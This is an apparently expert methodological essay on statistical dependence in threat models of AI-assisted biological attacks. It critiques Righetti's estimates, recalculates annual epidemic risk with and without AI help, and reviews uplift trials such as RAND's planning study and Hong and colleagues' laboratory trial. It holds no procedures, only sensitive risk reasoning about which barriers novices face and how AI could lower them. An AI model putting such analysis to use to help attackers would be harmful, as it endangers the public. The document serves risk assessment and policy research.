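Yang and Park are trying to estimate dependence weights from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear plant. They looked at pairs of actions in a start-up procedure and counted how often a student who failed at the first also failed at the second. The estimated weights for the eight pairs they report ranged from 20% to 100%. These are higher than the traditional values for low and moderate dependence, but each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials in which only one or two students failed at both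 actions.

The estimates also depend on the value used for p, the failure probability without dependence. Yang and Park assumed 0.1%, taken from another method, because they thought that earlier actions had already affected every failure rate in their data. But the students failed much more often than 0.1% of the time. For one pair of actions, 53% of those who failed at the first also failed at the second, which gives a weight of 53% if p is 0.1%. If p is instead the overall failure rate for the second action, about 33%, the weight is only 30%. Some of the apparent dependence could therefore be due to the difficulty of the task. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and list the assumed 0.1% among its limitations.

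THERP has two further problems as a model of L and O. Its formulas don't include P(L), so they give the same conditional rate whether half of the group or one person in a thousand can do the laboratory work. If P(L) were 40%, high dependence would still give a conditional rate of 60%, above the 50% ceiling for that case. The levels also run only from zero to complete dependence, so they can't represent a negative relationship. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, contrast this with probability theory, where dependence also includes cases in which an error makes a later success more likely.

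An analyst could still use the levels to express a rough opinion, since "moderate" and "high" are easy to discuss and 31% and 60% are reasonable values to try. But these values come from a convention about operators in control rooms, and writing "high dependence (THERP)" beside one may make readers think there is evidence for it.

### The latent normal model

The fifth method, a latent bivariate normal model, assumes that each person in the group has two unobserved scores, one for laboratory ability and one for operational ability. Each score follows a bell curve across the group, and a person succeeds at a stage if their score for it is above a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-offs to match the two success rates and then chooses a correlation between the scores.

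If 1% of the group pass the laboratory stage, the laboratory cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If 20% of the whole group would pass the operational stage, the operational cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the average. People who pass the laboratory stage have an average laboratory score of 2.67. If the correlation is 0.3, their average operational score is 0.3 × 2.67, or 0.80. This is just below the operational cut-off, so slightly fewer than half of them pass (48% by exact calculation).

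| Correlation between scores | Conditional rate | Could do both, of 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.1 | 13% | 13 |
| 0 | 20% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 38 |
| 0.3 | 48% | 48 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 71 |

The scores have a correlation of 0.3, but the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes is only about 0.07. An analyst who estimated one and entered it as the other would get a very different answer.

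Unlike in THERP, the conditional rate in this model depends on how rare laboratory success is. With the correlation at 0.3 and P(O) at 20%, the conditional rate is 33% if 20% of the group could do the laboratory work, 48% if 1% could, and 57% if 0.1% could. An analyst could therefore use the same correlation for biologists, STEM graduates and everyone else, and the model would make the largest adjustment for the group in which laboratory success is rarest. This fits Righetti's view that the rate needs more adjustment for novices than for experts.

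Few experts have an opinion about the correlation between two hidden scores, but they can be asked how often, when two actors are picked at random, the one who is better in the laboratory is also better at operational work. If the two abilities are unrelated, the answer is 50%. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 60%. An expert who answers between 55% and 65% implies a conditional rate between 33% and 66%.

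### Transparency and false precision

The latent normal model assumes that both abilities follow bell curves, and its result depends on how strongly they are correlated among the people best at laboratory work, about whom we know least. Its estimate of 48% is therefore not necessarily more reliable than Righetti's round 50%, even though it looks more scientific.

Analysts can change that part of the model with a *copula*, a function that links two variables without changing how each is distributed on its own. They can keep P(L), P(O) and the 60% answer to the question about two random actors. The usual normal copula then gives the 48%. A Gumbel copula, which links the variables more tightly at the top, gives 69%, and a Clayton copula, which links them more tightly at the bottom, gives 28%. A Gumbel copula suits cases where outstanding experimenters tend to be outstanding at everything, and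 a Clayton copula suits cases where incompetent people fail at everything but the best specialise.

*On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (*Risk Analysis*, 1999) found that the choice of algorithm or assumption can substantially change a simulation's output. Even a carefully estimated correlation coefficient therefore doesn't determine the result on its own.

A more cautious analyst could give only bounds on the conditional rate. A report written for Sandia National Laboratories reviews ways of calculating bounds when information about the dependence is incomplete. The bounds aren't much help in this case, because even if we assume that laboratory success doesn't make operational success less likely, the conditional rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

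It seems better to try a few values and give reasons for them, for example 30% if the skills are mostly separate, 50% if they overlap, and 70% if both depend mainly on the same general ability. The number of actors who could do both would then be 30, 50 or 70. This range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about laboratory success, which Righetti puts between 0.1% and 4% for STEM graduates, a factor of 40. Deciding between 48% and 52% is therefore not worth the effort. Using 20%, however, would make the estimate too low for every value of P(L) in Righetti's range.

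This favours Righetti's simple adjustment over a formal model for the final calculation, provided the analyst explains the adjustment. Formal models are more useful for checking the result. For instance, the analyst can use them to show that a conditional rate of 50% requires only a modest relationship between the two abilities, while 95% would require a very strong one.

### Two kinds of correlation

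Software that handles "correlated parameters" may be designed for a different problem. Risk models often use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain parameter, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The draws represent the analyst's uncertainty. P(L) might be 0.5% in one draw and 2% in the next, and both are guesses about the same group of people.

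Those guesses can be correlated. If the laboratory work turns out to be easier than the analyst thought, perhaps because people are more capable than expected, the operational work may be easier too. *Correlations Between Parameters in Risk Models* (Ades and Lu, 2003) notes that a simulation has to account for such correlations to assess the uncertainty correctly. This correlation is separate from whether the same individuals succeed at both stages.

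Suppose the analyst thinks P(L) is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, and P(O) is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, so the averages are still 1% and 20%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the average of P(L) × P(O) is 0.2%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the low values go together and the high values go together, half the draws give 0.05% and half give 0.45%, for an average of 0.25%. Even the strongest possible correlation therefore raises the average by only a quarter. If the conditional operational rate is actually 50%, the average should be 0.5%. No correlation between the two guesses can produce this, because the simulation still multiplies P(L) by the operational rate for the whole group in every draw.

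Correlation affects the average more when the uncertainty is wider. Righetti's ranges are 0.1% to 4% for laboratory success among STEM graduates and 10% to 60% for operational success among novices in general. If both are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms raises the average product by about a third. It also widens the 90% range, from a top about 60 times the bottom to one about 125 times the bottom. It doesn't change the median, whereas replacing P(O) with P(O | L) changes both the average and the median.

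*Relaxation of the parameter independence assumption in the bootComb R package* (2022) describes a tool for combining parameters whose uncertainties are correlated. The user enters a table of correlations between the parameters, and the software uses a normal copula to calculate the uncertainty in their combination. The paper presents this as a way to test how sensitive a result is to the assumed dependence, since the true dependence may be hard to know. Vivarium's *Risk Correlation*, a documentation page for a health simulation, covers correlation between risk factors across simulated people. The program can draw two of a person's risk factors together from a bivariate normal distribution, or draw one first and then use conditional probabilities for the other. Replacing the risk factors with laboratory and operational ability would give the latent normal model.

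The kind of correlation a method handles depends on what each random draw represents. If each draw is a person, the method can estimate P(O | L). If each draw is a possible value of P(L) for the whole group, the method can only describe uncertainty about its input rates. A thorough model might need both kinds, with laboratory and operational success correlated among the people within each draw and uncertainties about the rates correlated across draws.

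Righetti writes that an analyst could add a formal correlation parameter by following the steps in Burgess (2022), but he doesn't say which kind of correlation he means, and the work is missing from his reference list. Correlating the ranges for L and O in his Monte Carlo simulation would be easy, but it wouldn't answer the reviewers' objection if the rate for O still described novices in general.

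### Whom to recruit for tests of operational barriers

Experiments could replace some of this judgement. Righetti suggests that realistic tests of existing safeguards would improve the operational estimate. Such a test measures its participants' success rate, so its value to the model depends on who they are.

In the example with three ability groups, 20% of randomly chosen volunteers would get past the operational barriers, which would make the barriers look fairly strong, but 43% of the people who could do the laboratory work would get past them. Testers who are too capable would make the barriers look too weak. If a team of security professionals succeeded 90% of the time, we would still know little about how novices working alone would do. Testers' affiliation can matter as much as their ability. Righetti describes a dispute over one test of suppliers' safeguards, in which an industry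 group objected that the testers belonged to a trusted organisation and that an outsider would not have succeeded.

The most direct design would give participants a laboratory trial, then a harmless planning exercise, and count the exercise results only for those who passed the trial. If 10 of 1,000 novices passed the trial and 5 of those 10 succeeded at the exercise, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional rate would run from 19% to 81%.

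Recruiting people who have already done something comparably difficult would be cheaper. If 50 of 100 such recruits succeeded, the interval would be 40% to 60%. They would have to resemble novices in other ways, since someone who learned the skills in a job also has a professional's training and contacts. Alternatively, researchers could measure volunteers' ability, recruit equal numbers from the high, middle and low groups, and weight the results by each group's share of laboratory successes. In the example, those shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the weighted rate would again be 43%. Random recruitment would work poorly here because a sample of 200 would include only about 10 people of high ability.

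The choice of participants also affects how much an AI system seems to help. Righetti's proposed test for an "AI Ops Coach" relies on the average score of plans by STEM graduates. Suppose such a system raised everyone's chance of operational success to at least 50%, but did nothing for people already above that. The rate for the whole group would rise from 20% to 50%. For the people who could do the laboratory work without help, it would rise only from 43% to 53%, because most of them were already above 50%. A system that mainly helped strong planners would instead raise the rate more for these people than for the whole group, and an average over all participants could make it look harmless. Researchers could detect either pattern by reporting results separately for the participants most like those who pass the laboratory stage.

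## What the adjustment does to a published risk estimate, with and without AI help

In the main text, Righetti raises the operational success rate for novices from about 20% to 50%, but his published risk estimates appear to be based on a much smaller increase. The parameter table after that passage gives 26%, and the summary table at the front gives 33%.

The 26% and the 33% may be the median and the average of the same distribution. The parameter table gives novices a 90% range of 10% to 70%. If the rate is lognormal, that range implies a median of 26% and an average of about 32%. The 50% figure would then be near the 86th percentile, which is too high to be either one.

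The counts in the parameter table imply another rate, 40%, because 100,000 of the 250,000 STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work could also do the operational work. The counts for the three groups add up to 171,000, but the total in the table is 89,000. Perhaps the group figures are averages, which a few very large simulated values can pull up, and the total is a median.

### Recalculating the annual risk

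Readers can check which rate the published results reflect by multiplying the point estimates themselves. In the AI scenario, an AI system has passed two tests. It enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to complete the laboratory work in a trial, and it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. Righetti changes these inputs:

| Group | People | Laboratory success, without and with AI | Attempts per million people a year, without and with AI |
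|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 |

The estimate assumes that AI help doubles the rate of attempts for the two novice groups, because more people might try if they knew that AI had improved their chances. With or without AI help, biologists have an operational success rate of about 65%, and a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic.

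For biologists without AI, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 people who could do both the laboratory and the operational work. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year and a 20% chance of an epidemic, they contribute about 0.12 percentage points to the annual risk. With an operational rate of 26%, STEM graduates contribute 0.03 points and everyone else 0.005, for a total annual risk of 0.15%.

The next table repeats this calculation for each novice rate. The results are new arithmetic, not Righetti's own figures.

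| Novice operational rate | Annual epidemic risk without AI | Annual epidemic risk with AI | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% (unadjusted) | 0.15% | 0.9% | 6-fold |
| 26% (parameter table) | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
| 33% (summary table) | 0.16% | 1.4% | 8-fold |
| 50% (main text) | 0.19% | 2.0% | 10-fold |

Without AI, raising the novice rate from 20% to 50% increases the risk by only about 30%, because biologists account for most of the risk (81% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher). In the AI scenario, biologists account for 25% or less, so the same change more than doubles the risk.

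The published estimates are 0.15% a year without AI, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, and 1.05% with AI, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. The 26% row matches these most closely. The published number of people who could do both kinds of work in the AI scenario, 981,000, is also closer to the 1.1 million that the point estimates give at a 26% rate than to the 2.1 million at 50%. The published results come from simulations, so they needn't match the point estimates exactly, but the simulations probably didn't use the 50% rate. If they didn't, the headline estimate includes an adjustment factor of 1.3 rather than the 2.5 argued for in the text.

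One row in the summary tables mislabels the operational success rates as the share of actors "caught or stopped", which could cause a larger error. Someone who took the label literally would give biologists a success rate of 33% and novices 67%. Without AI, the risk would still come out at 0.15%, because the two mistakes happen to cancel. With AI, it would be 2.4%. Reproducing the baseline result therefore doesn't prove that someone has read the table correctly.

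### What the difference means for the published conclusions

Righetti estimates that the AI scenario would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. If deaths rise in proportion to epidemic risk, a novice rate of 50% would make the increase about 22,000 deaths, or $190 billion. The unadjusted 20% would make it a little under 10,000 deaths.

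He concludes that the scenario would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, which sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All three estimates are in the thousands of deaths, so the choice of operational rate doesn't affect that conclusion. The choice would matter more to someone comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it might prevent.

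The eleven reviewers were somewhat less worried. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% a year (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). Righetti had told them to expect a higher operational rate among people who could do the laboratory work, but they didn't give higher rates than he did. For people without a doctorate in biology or a STEM degree, their median range was 5.5% to 40%, compared with his 10% to 70%.

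The six experts among them also expected AI to add fewer capable people. Their median rose from 75,000 to 350,000, a little under 5-fold, while Righetti's rose 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The experts could override the model in these final estimates and gave many reasons for doing so, including the cost of supplies and doubts that AI would solve a lone actor's technical problems. The smaller increase therefore can't be attributed to any one parameter.

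Respondents to the larger forecasting survey gave higher estimates, about 0.3% a year without AI and 2% with it. Righetti suggests that the survey's baseline was higher than his partly because it included epidemics caused by laboratory accidents. The same could be true of the 2%, so it may support the 50% row less than it appears to.

### How AI help weakens selection

The 2.0% in the last row is based on the assumption that novices who succeed in the laboratory with AI help are as good at operational work as the few who succeed without it. But if the laboratory work becomes easier, success at it is weaker evidence that a person is good at operational work.

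The earlier example with two types of actor shows how large the effect could be. Of the 10,000 actors, 200 were capable, with a 40% chance of laboratory success and a 70% chance of operational success. For the other 9,800, those chances were 0.2% and 19% respectively. Suppose an AI system doesn't help the capable actors but raises the others' chance of laboratory success to 10.4%, so that 11% of the whole group succeeds in the laboratory.

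| | Without AI | With AI help in the laboratory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capable actors who could do the laboratory work | 80 | 80 |
| Others who could do the laboratory work | 20 | 1,020 |
| Could do both | 60 | 250 |
| P(O \| L) | 60% | 23% |

With the AI system, laboratory success becomes 11 times as common, but the number of people who could succeed at both laboratory and operational work rises only about 4-fold. This is because the 1,000 people the system adds to the laboratory-capable group have only the ordinary 19% chance of operational success.

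With AI help, the adjustment factor falls from 3 to 1.13. Multiplying the separate rates would now give 220 people who could do both, close to the correct 250. An analyst who kept the 60% from the case without AI would get 660.

The size of the increase depends on three numbers. Let k be the number of times more common laboratory success becomes, c the operational rate among people who could already succeed in the laboratory, and m the rate among those whom the AI system adds. If the AI system doesn't change anyone's operational ability, then:

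**increase in people who could do both = 1 + (k − 1) × m / c**

In the example this is 1 + 10 × 0.19 / 0.60, or 4.2. The increase equals k only if the added people are as good at operational work as the original ones. A laboratory trial measures k but not m or c, which are operational rates.

The example is extreme because the AI system helps only the less capable type. It might instead make the work easier for everybody, so the next-best people would benefit first. The latent normal model can represent this with a lower laboratory cut-off that 11% of the group passes. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two abilities, selection still weakens, but much less than in the example. P(O | L) falls from 48% to 37%, and the number of people who could do both rises about 8-fold.

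An AI system could also make perseverance less important. According to Righetti, a large rise in novices' success would probably require helping people who would otherwise give up after three to six months, as well as those who would persist for a year. In the earlier perseverance example, most laboratory successes came from people who kept going for at least a year, and P(O | L) was 39%. Suppose that, with AI help, the four groups, from least to most persistent, have laboratory success rates of 5%, 15%, 25% and 40%. About 11% of all actors would then succeed in the laboratory, and P(O | L) would fall to 30% under the same assumed operational rates as before.

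These figures are all invented, but P(O | L) falls in each case. It would stay the same only if the AI system helped people in proportion to their existing chances. A system that only experts could use well might do that, or even strengthen selection. Righetti's scenario differs because its defining feature is a large increase in success among novices.

### Does operational help from AI make up for it?

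Righetti addresses the problem in a footnote, where he assumes that AI makes operational success easier but also lets people with less innate ability reach that stage, and that these two effects roughly cancel. He therefore uses the same operational success rates with and without AI, even though the scenario's name includes an "AI Ops Coach".

To test the assumption, suppose the novices whom AI adds to the laboratory-capable group would have a 20% operational success rate without further help. The middle column of results below shows the epidemic risk if AI helps only with laboratory work. The last column shows the risk if AI also helps enough with operational work to restore the original rate, as Righetti assumes. Both columns use his higher attempt rates and keep biologists' operational success rate at 65%.

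| Novice operational rate without AI | Risk without AI | Risk with laboratory help only | Risk if operational help restores the rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0.15% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 26% | 0.15% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.19% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

If AI helps only in the laboratory, the starting rate hardly matters, because the newcomers outnumber the original laboratory-capable STEM graduates by ten to one. The correct conditional rate for the combined group is then about 23%, even if it was 50% for the original graduates. This removes most of the reason to adjust the AI estimate, but not the reason to adjust the baseline. If AI lowered the threshold for laboratory success equally for everyone, as in the latent normal model, the risk with laboratory help only would be about 1.6%.

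How much operational help AI must give for the two effects to cancel depends on the starting rate. With the 26% from the parameter table, AI would have to raise the newcomers' rate by only 6 percentage points, from 20% to 26%. With the 50% from the text, it would have to raise it by 30 points. The footnote's assumption is therefore modest if the model used 26%, but much stronger for a reader who accepts the argument for 50%.

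There isn't much evidence on whether AI could provide that much help. The threshold for the AI Ops Coach is a score for written plans, and nobody has worked out how a rise from 3.5 to 7 out of 9 would change the share of people who succeed. A satisfactory plan can still fail when someone tries to carry it out. One reviewer raised the operational rate only slightly for the AI scenario and doubted that this rate was a useful parameter to estimate. Four others made a similar comment.

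The help could also more than cancel the loss. In Righetti's table of thresholds, an AI Ops Coach would turn acquiring materials from a "medium" step into an "easy" one. A 26% success rate seems low if one of the main obstacles has become easy, although O also covers setting up a laboratory, detection and dispersal. If the newcomers had a 70% operational success rate and the original novices stayed at 50%, the annual risk would be 2.6%.

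Estimating the two effects separately may be better than assuming they cancel. An analyst could first estimate the newcomers' operational success rate without help, and then how much an AI system would raise it.

### An AI system as a shared cause

AI can also strengthen the correlation between the two stages. If the same system helps with both, then access to it, or skill in using it, is a shared cause of success in both.

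Suppose each of the 10,000 actors has a 1% chance of laboratory success and a 20% chance of operational success. A quarter of them then get access to an AI system that raises their chances to 41% and 50%.

| | With access | Without access | Whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actors | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Could do the laboratory work | 1,025 | 75 | 1,100 |
| Could do the operational work | 1,250 | 1,500 | 2,750 |
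| Could do both | 513 | 15 | 528 |

As in the previous examples, 11% of the group can now do the laboratory work. Of these people, 48% can also do the operational work (P(O | L)), compared with 27.5% of the whole group, because 93% of them have the AI system. Multiplying the separate rates for the whole group would give about 300 people who can do both, but the correct number is 528. Before the AI system arrived, the stages were independent, so no adjustment was needed.

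An analyst can treat this like the earlier ability groups, by multiplying the rates separately for people with and without access. People with access would still differ in ability, so the analyst would also need a conditional rate for them.

Restrictions on access could strengthen the correlation further. If a company gives unrestricted help only to vetted users, or cuts off people who appear to be planning harm, someone who loses access loses help at both stages. Fewer people would succeed overall, but those who still had access would make up a larger share of the successes. An analyst who estimated the restriction's effect on each stage separately and then multiplied the results could get the combined effect wrong.

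Whether AI raises or lowers the conditional rate overall depends on who gets the help. AI reduces the differences between people if everyone has the same system and it helps the weakest most, but it adds a new difference if only some people have it or can use it well. A model can include both effects, but a single correlation parameter carried over from the no-AI case would probably miss them.

### Trials of attack planning and biological knowledge

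The plan-scoring scale comes from an early study by RAND, an American research institute. Small teams wrote plans for a biological attack, some with language models and some with only the internet, and expert judges scored the plans. Scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The three-person internet-only teams averaged 3.5 out of 9, a score labelled "problematic" on the scale. Righetti uses this average as his starting point for the AI Ops Coach.

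This result applies to the models of 2023 and provides little evidence about current ones. Research in this field often lags behind the models. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a June 2025 roundtable where one participant complained that research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

The RAND study comes closest of these trials to measuring O, but it measured the quality of plans, not whether anyone could carry them out. It also scored teams and didn't test their members in a laboratory, so even if AI had greatly improved the plans, the study couldn't have shown whether the best planners were also the most likely to succeed at laboratory work.

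More recent results on knowledge are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and completed other tasks on a computer, with or without access to language models. Access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%.

That does not imply a threefold rise in L, because these tests involve no laboratory work, and someone who can find the right answer may still be unable to carry out the procedure.

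### The largest laboratory trial so far

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as one of the senior authors) reports a much more direct test of laboratory success. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The others could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

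The participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6.

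For the core sequence, a 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That excludes the 10-point improvement in Righetti's AI Lab Coach threshold, at least for these tasks and models. But the models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

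The 6.6% success rate in the internet group also shouldn't replace the 1% in Righetti's baseline. The trial divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so completing all three was probably easier than completing a whole project. However, participants had only eight weeks, which made success harder. Forecasters had expected much higher rates in the trial, 12% without AI and 27% with it, which is a reason to be cautious about using similar surveys to estimate L.

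Because Hong and colleagues provided the materials and the laboratory, their trial measured L and almost none of O. Its result is therefore easier to use in a threat model than one from a trial that mixes the stages. In the hypothetical trial that defines the AI Lab Coach threshold, participants would have to buy some of their own supplies. The success rate would already reflect some of the difficulty of acquiring materials, so multiplying it by O would count that difficulty twice.

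### What the trial suggests about selection

The trial's results fit one premise of the shared-cause argument, that laboratory success depends partly on a general ability that might also help with operational work. In the internet group, people with higher scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95. Prior biology experience didn't predict success, although all the participants were novices and differed little in experience.

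The link between reasoning and success was about as strong in the AI group (odds ratio 1.84), though the estimate was less certain and not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that how much AI helped people depended on their reasoning scores. In the two-type example, by contrast, AI helps only the less capable actors.

Even if the odds ratio between reasoning and success stays the same, selection for reasoning weakens as a task becomes easier. Suppose one person has twice the odds of success of another. If the second person has a 1% chance of success, the first has a 2% chance and is twice as likely to succeed. If the second person's chance is 55%, the first person's is 71%, which is only 1.3 times as likely. Cell culture was already too easy for strong selection, and too few people completed the harder tasks for Hong and colleagues to run the same analysis.

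They also checked whether heavier use of AI predicted success at cell culture, which matters if AI is to act as a shared cause. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). People who used AI more were not clearly more successful. The odds ratio was 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Heavy use is also a poor measure of skill, since someone who is struggling may ask more questions.

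Perseverance is harder to study in a trial like this one. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, offered a bonus for finishing, and recorded an average attendance of 37 out of 39 sessions. Real actors have no such encouragement. Righetti estimates that only 32% of actors who put in a month of effort would continue for three. If 11% of those who stayed for three months succeeded, they would make up 3.5% of all actors, plus any who succeeded later. Raising L from 1% to 11%, as his AI scenario does, may therefore overstate the effect of passing the laboratory threshold. A trial that keeps nearly everyone working also removes most differences in perseverance, which are one of the main reasons to expect a correlation between L and O.

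### Why none of these trials gives the conditional rate

To estimate P(O | L), researchers have to test the same people at both stages. The RAND study tested planning and the trial by Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work, but the two studies had different participants.

Following a laboratory trial with a harmless planning exercise, as suggested earlier, would solve this, but few participants would reach the exercise. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only nine people completed the core sequence. The hypothetical trial in Righetti's threshold has 100 participants. If they were split evenly and 11% of the AI group succeeded, five or six people with AI would reach the exercise, and perhaps one without. A trial large enough to detect a big improvement in the laboratory can still be far too small to measure the correlation.

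Comparing only the people in each group who succeed in the laboratory would also be misleading. In the two-type example, suppose AI raises the less capable type's chance of laboratory success to 10.4% and also raises everyone's chance of operational success by 10 percentage points. Among people who succeed in the laboratory, the operational success rate would be 60% without AI and 33% with it. AI would appear to make people much worse at operational work, even though it improved everyone's chances. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the subsets who pass the laboratory stage.

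Researchers can avoid this by measuring what share of the people assigned to each group pass both stages. In this example, that is 0.6% without AI and 3.6% with it, a 6-fold increase. This share is also the right input for a threat model, which uses P(L) and P(O | L) only as a product. The conditional rates are still useful for explaining the increase, provided nobody treats the difference between them as the effect of AI on operational success.
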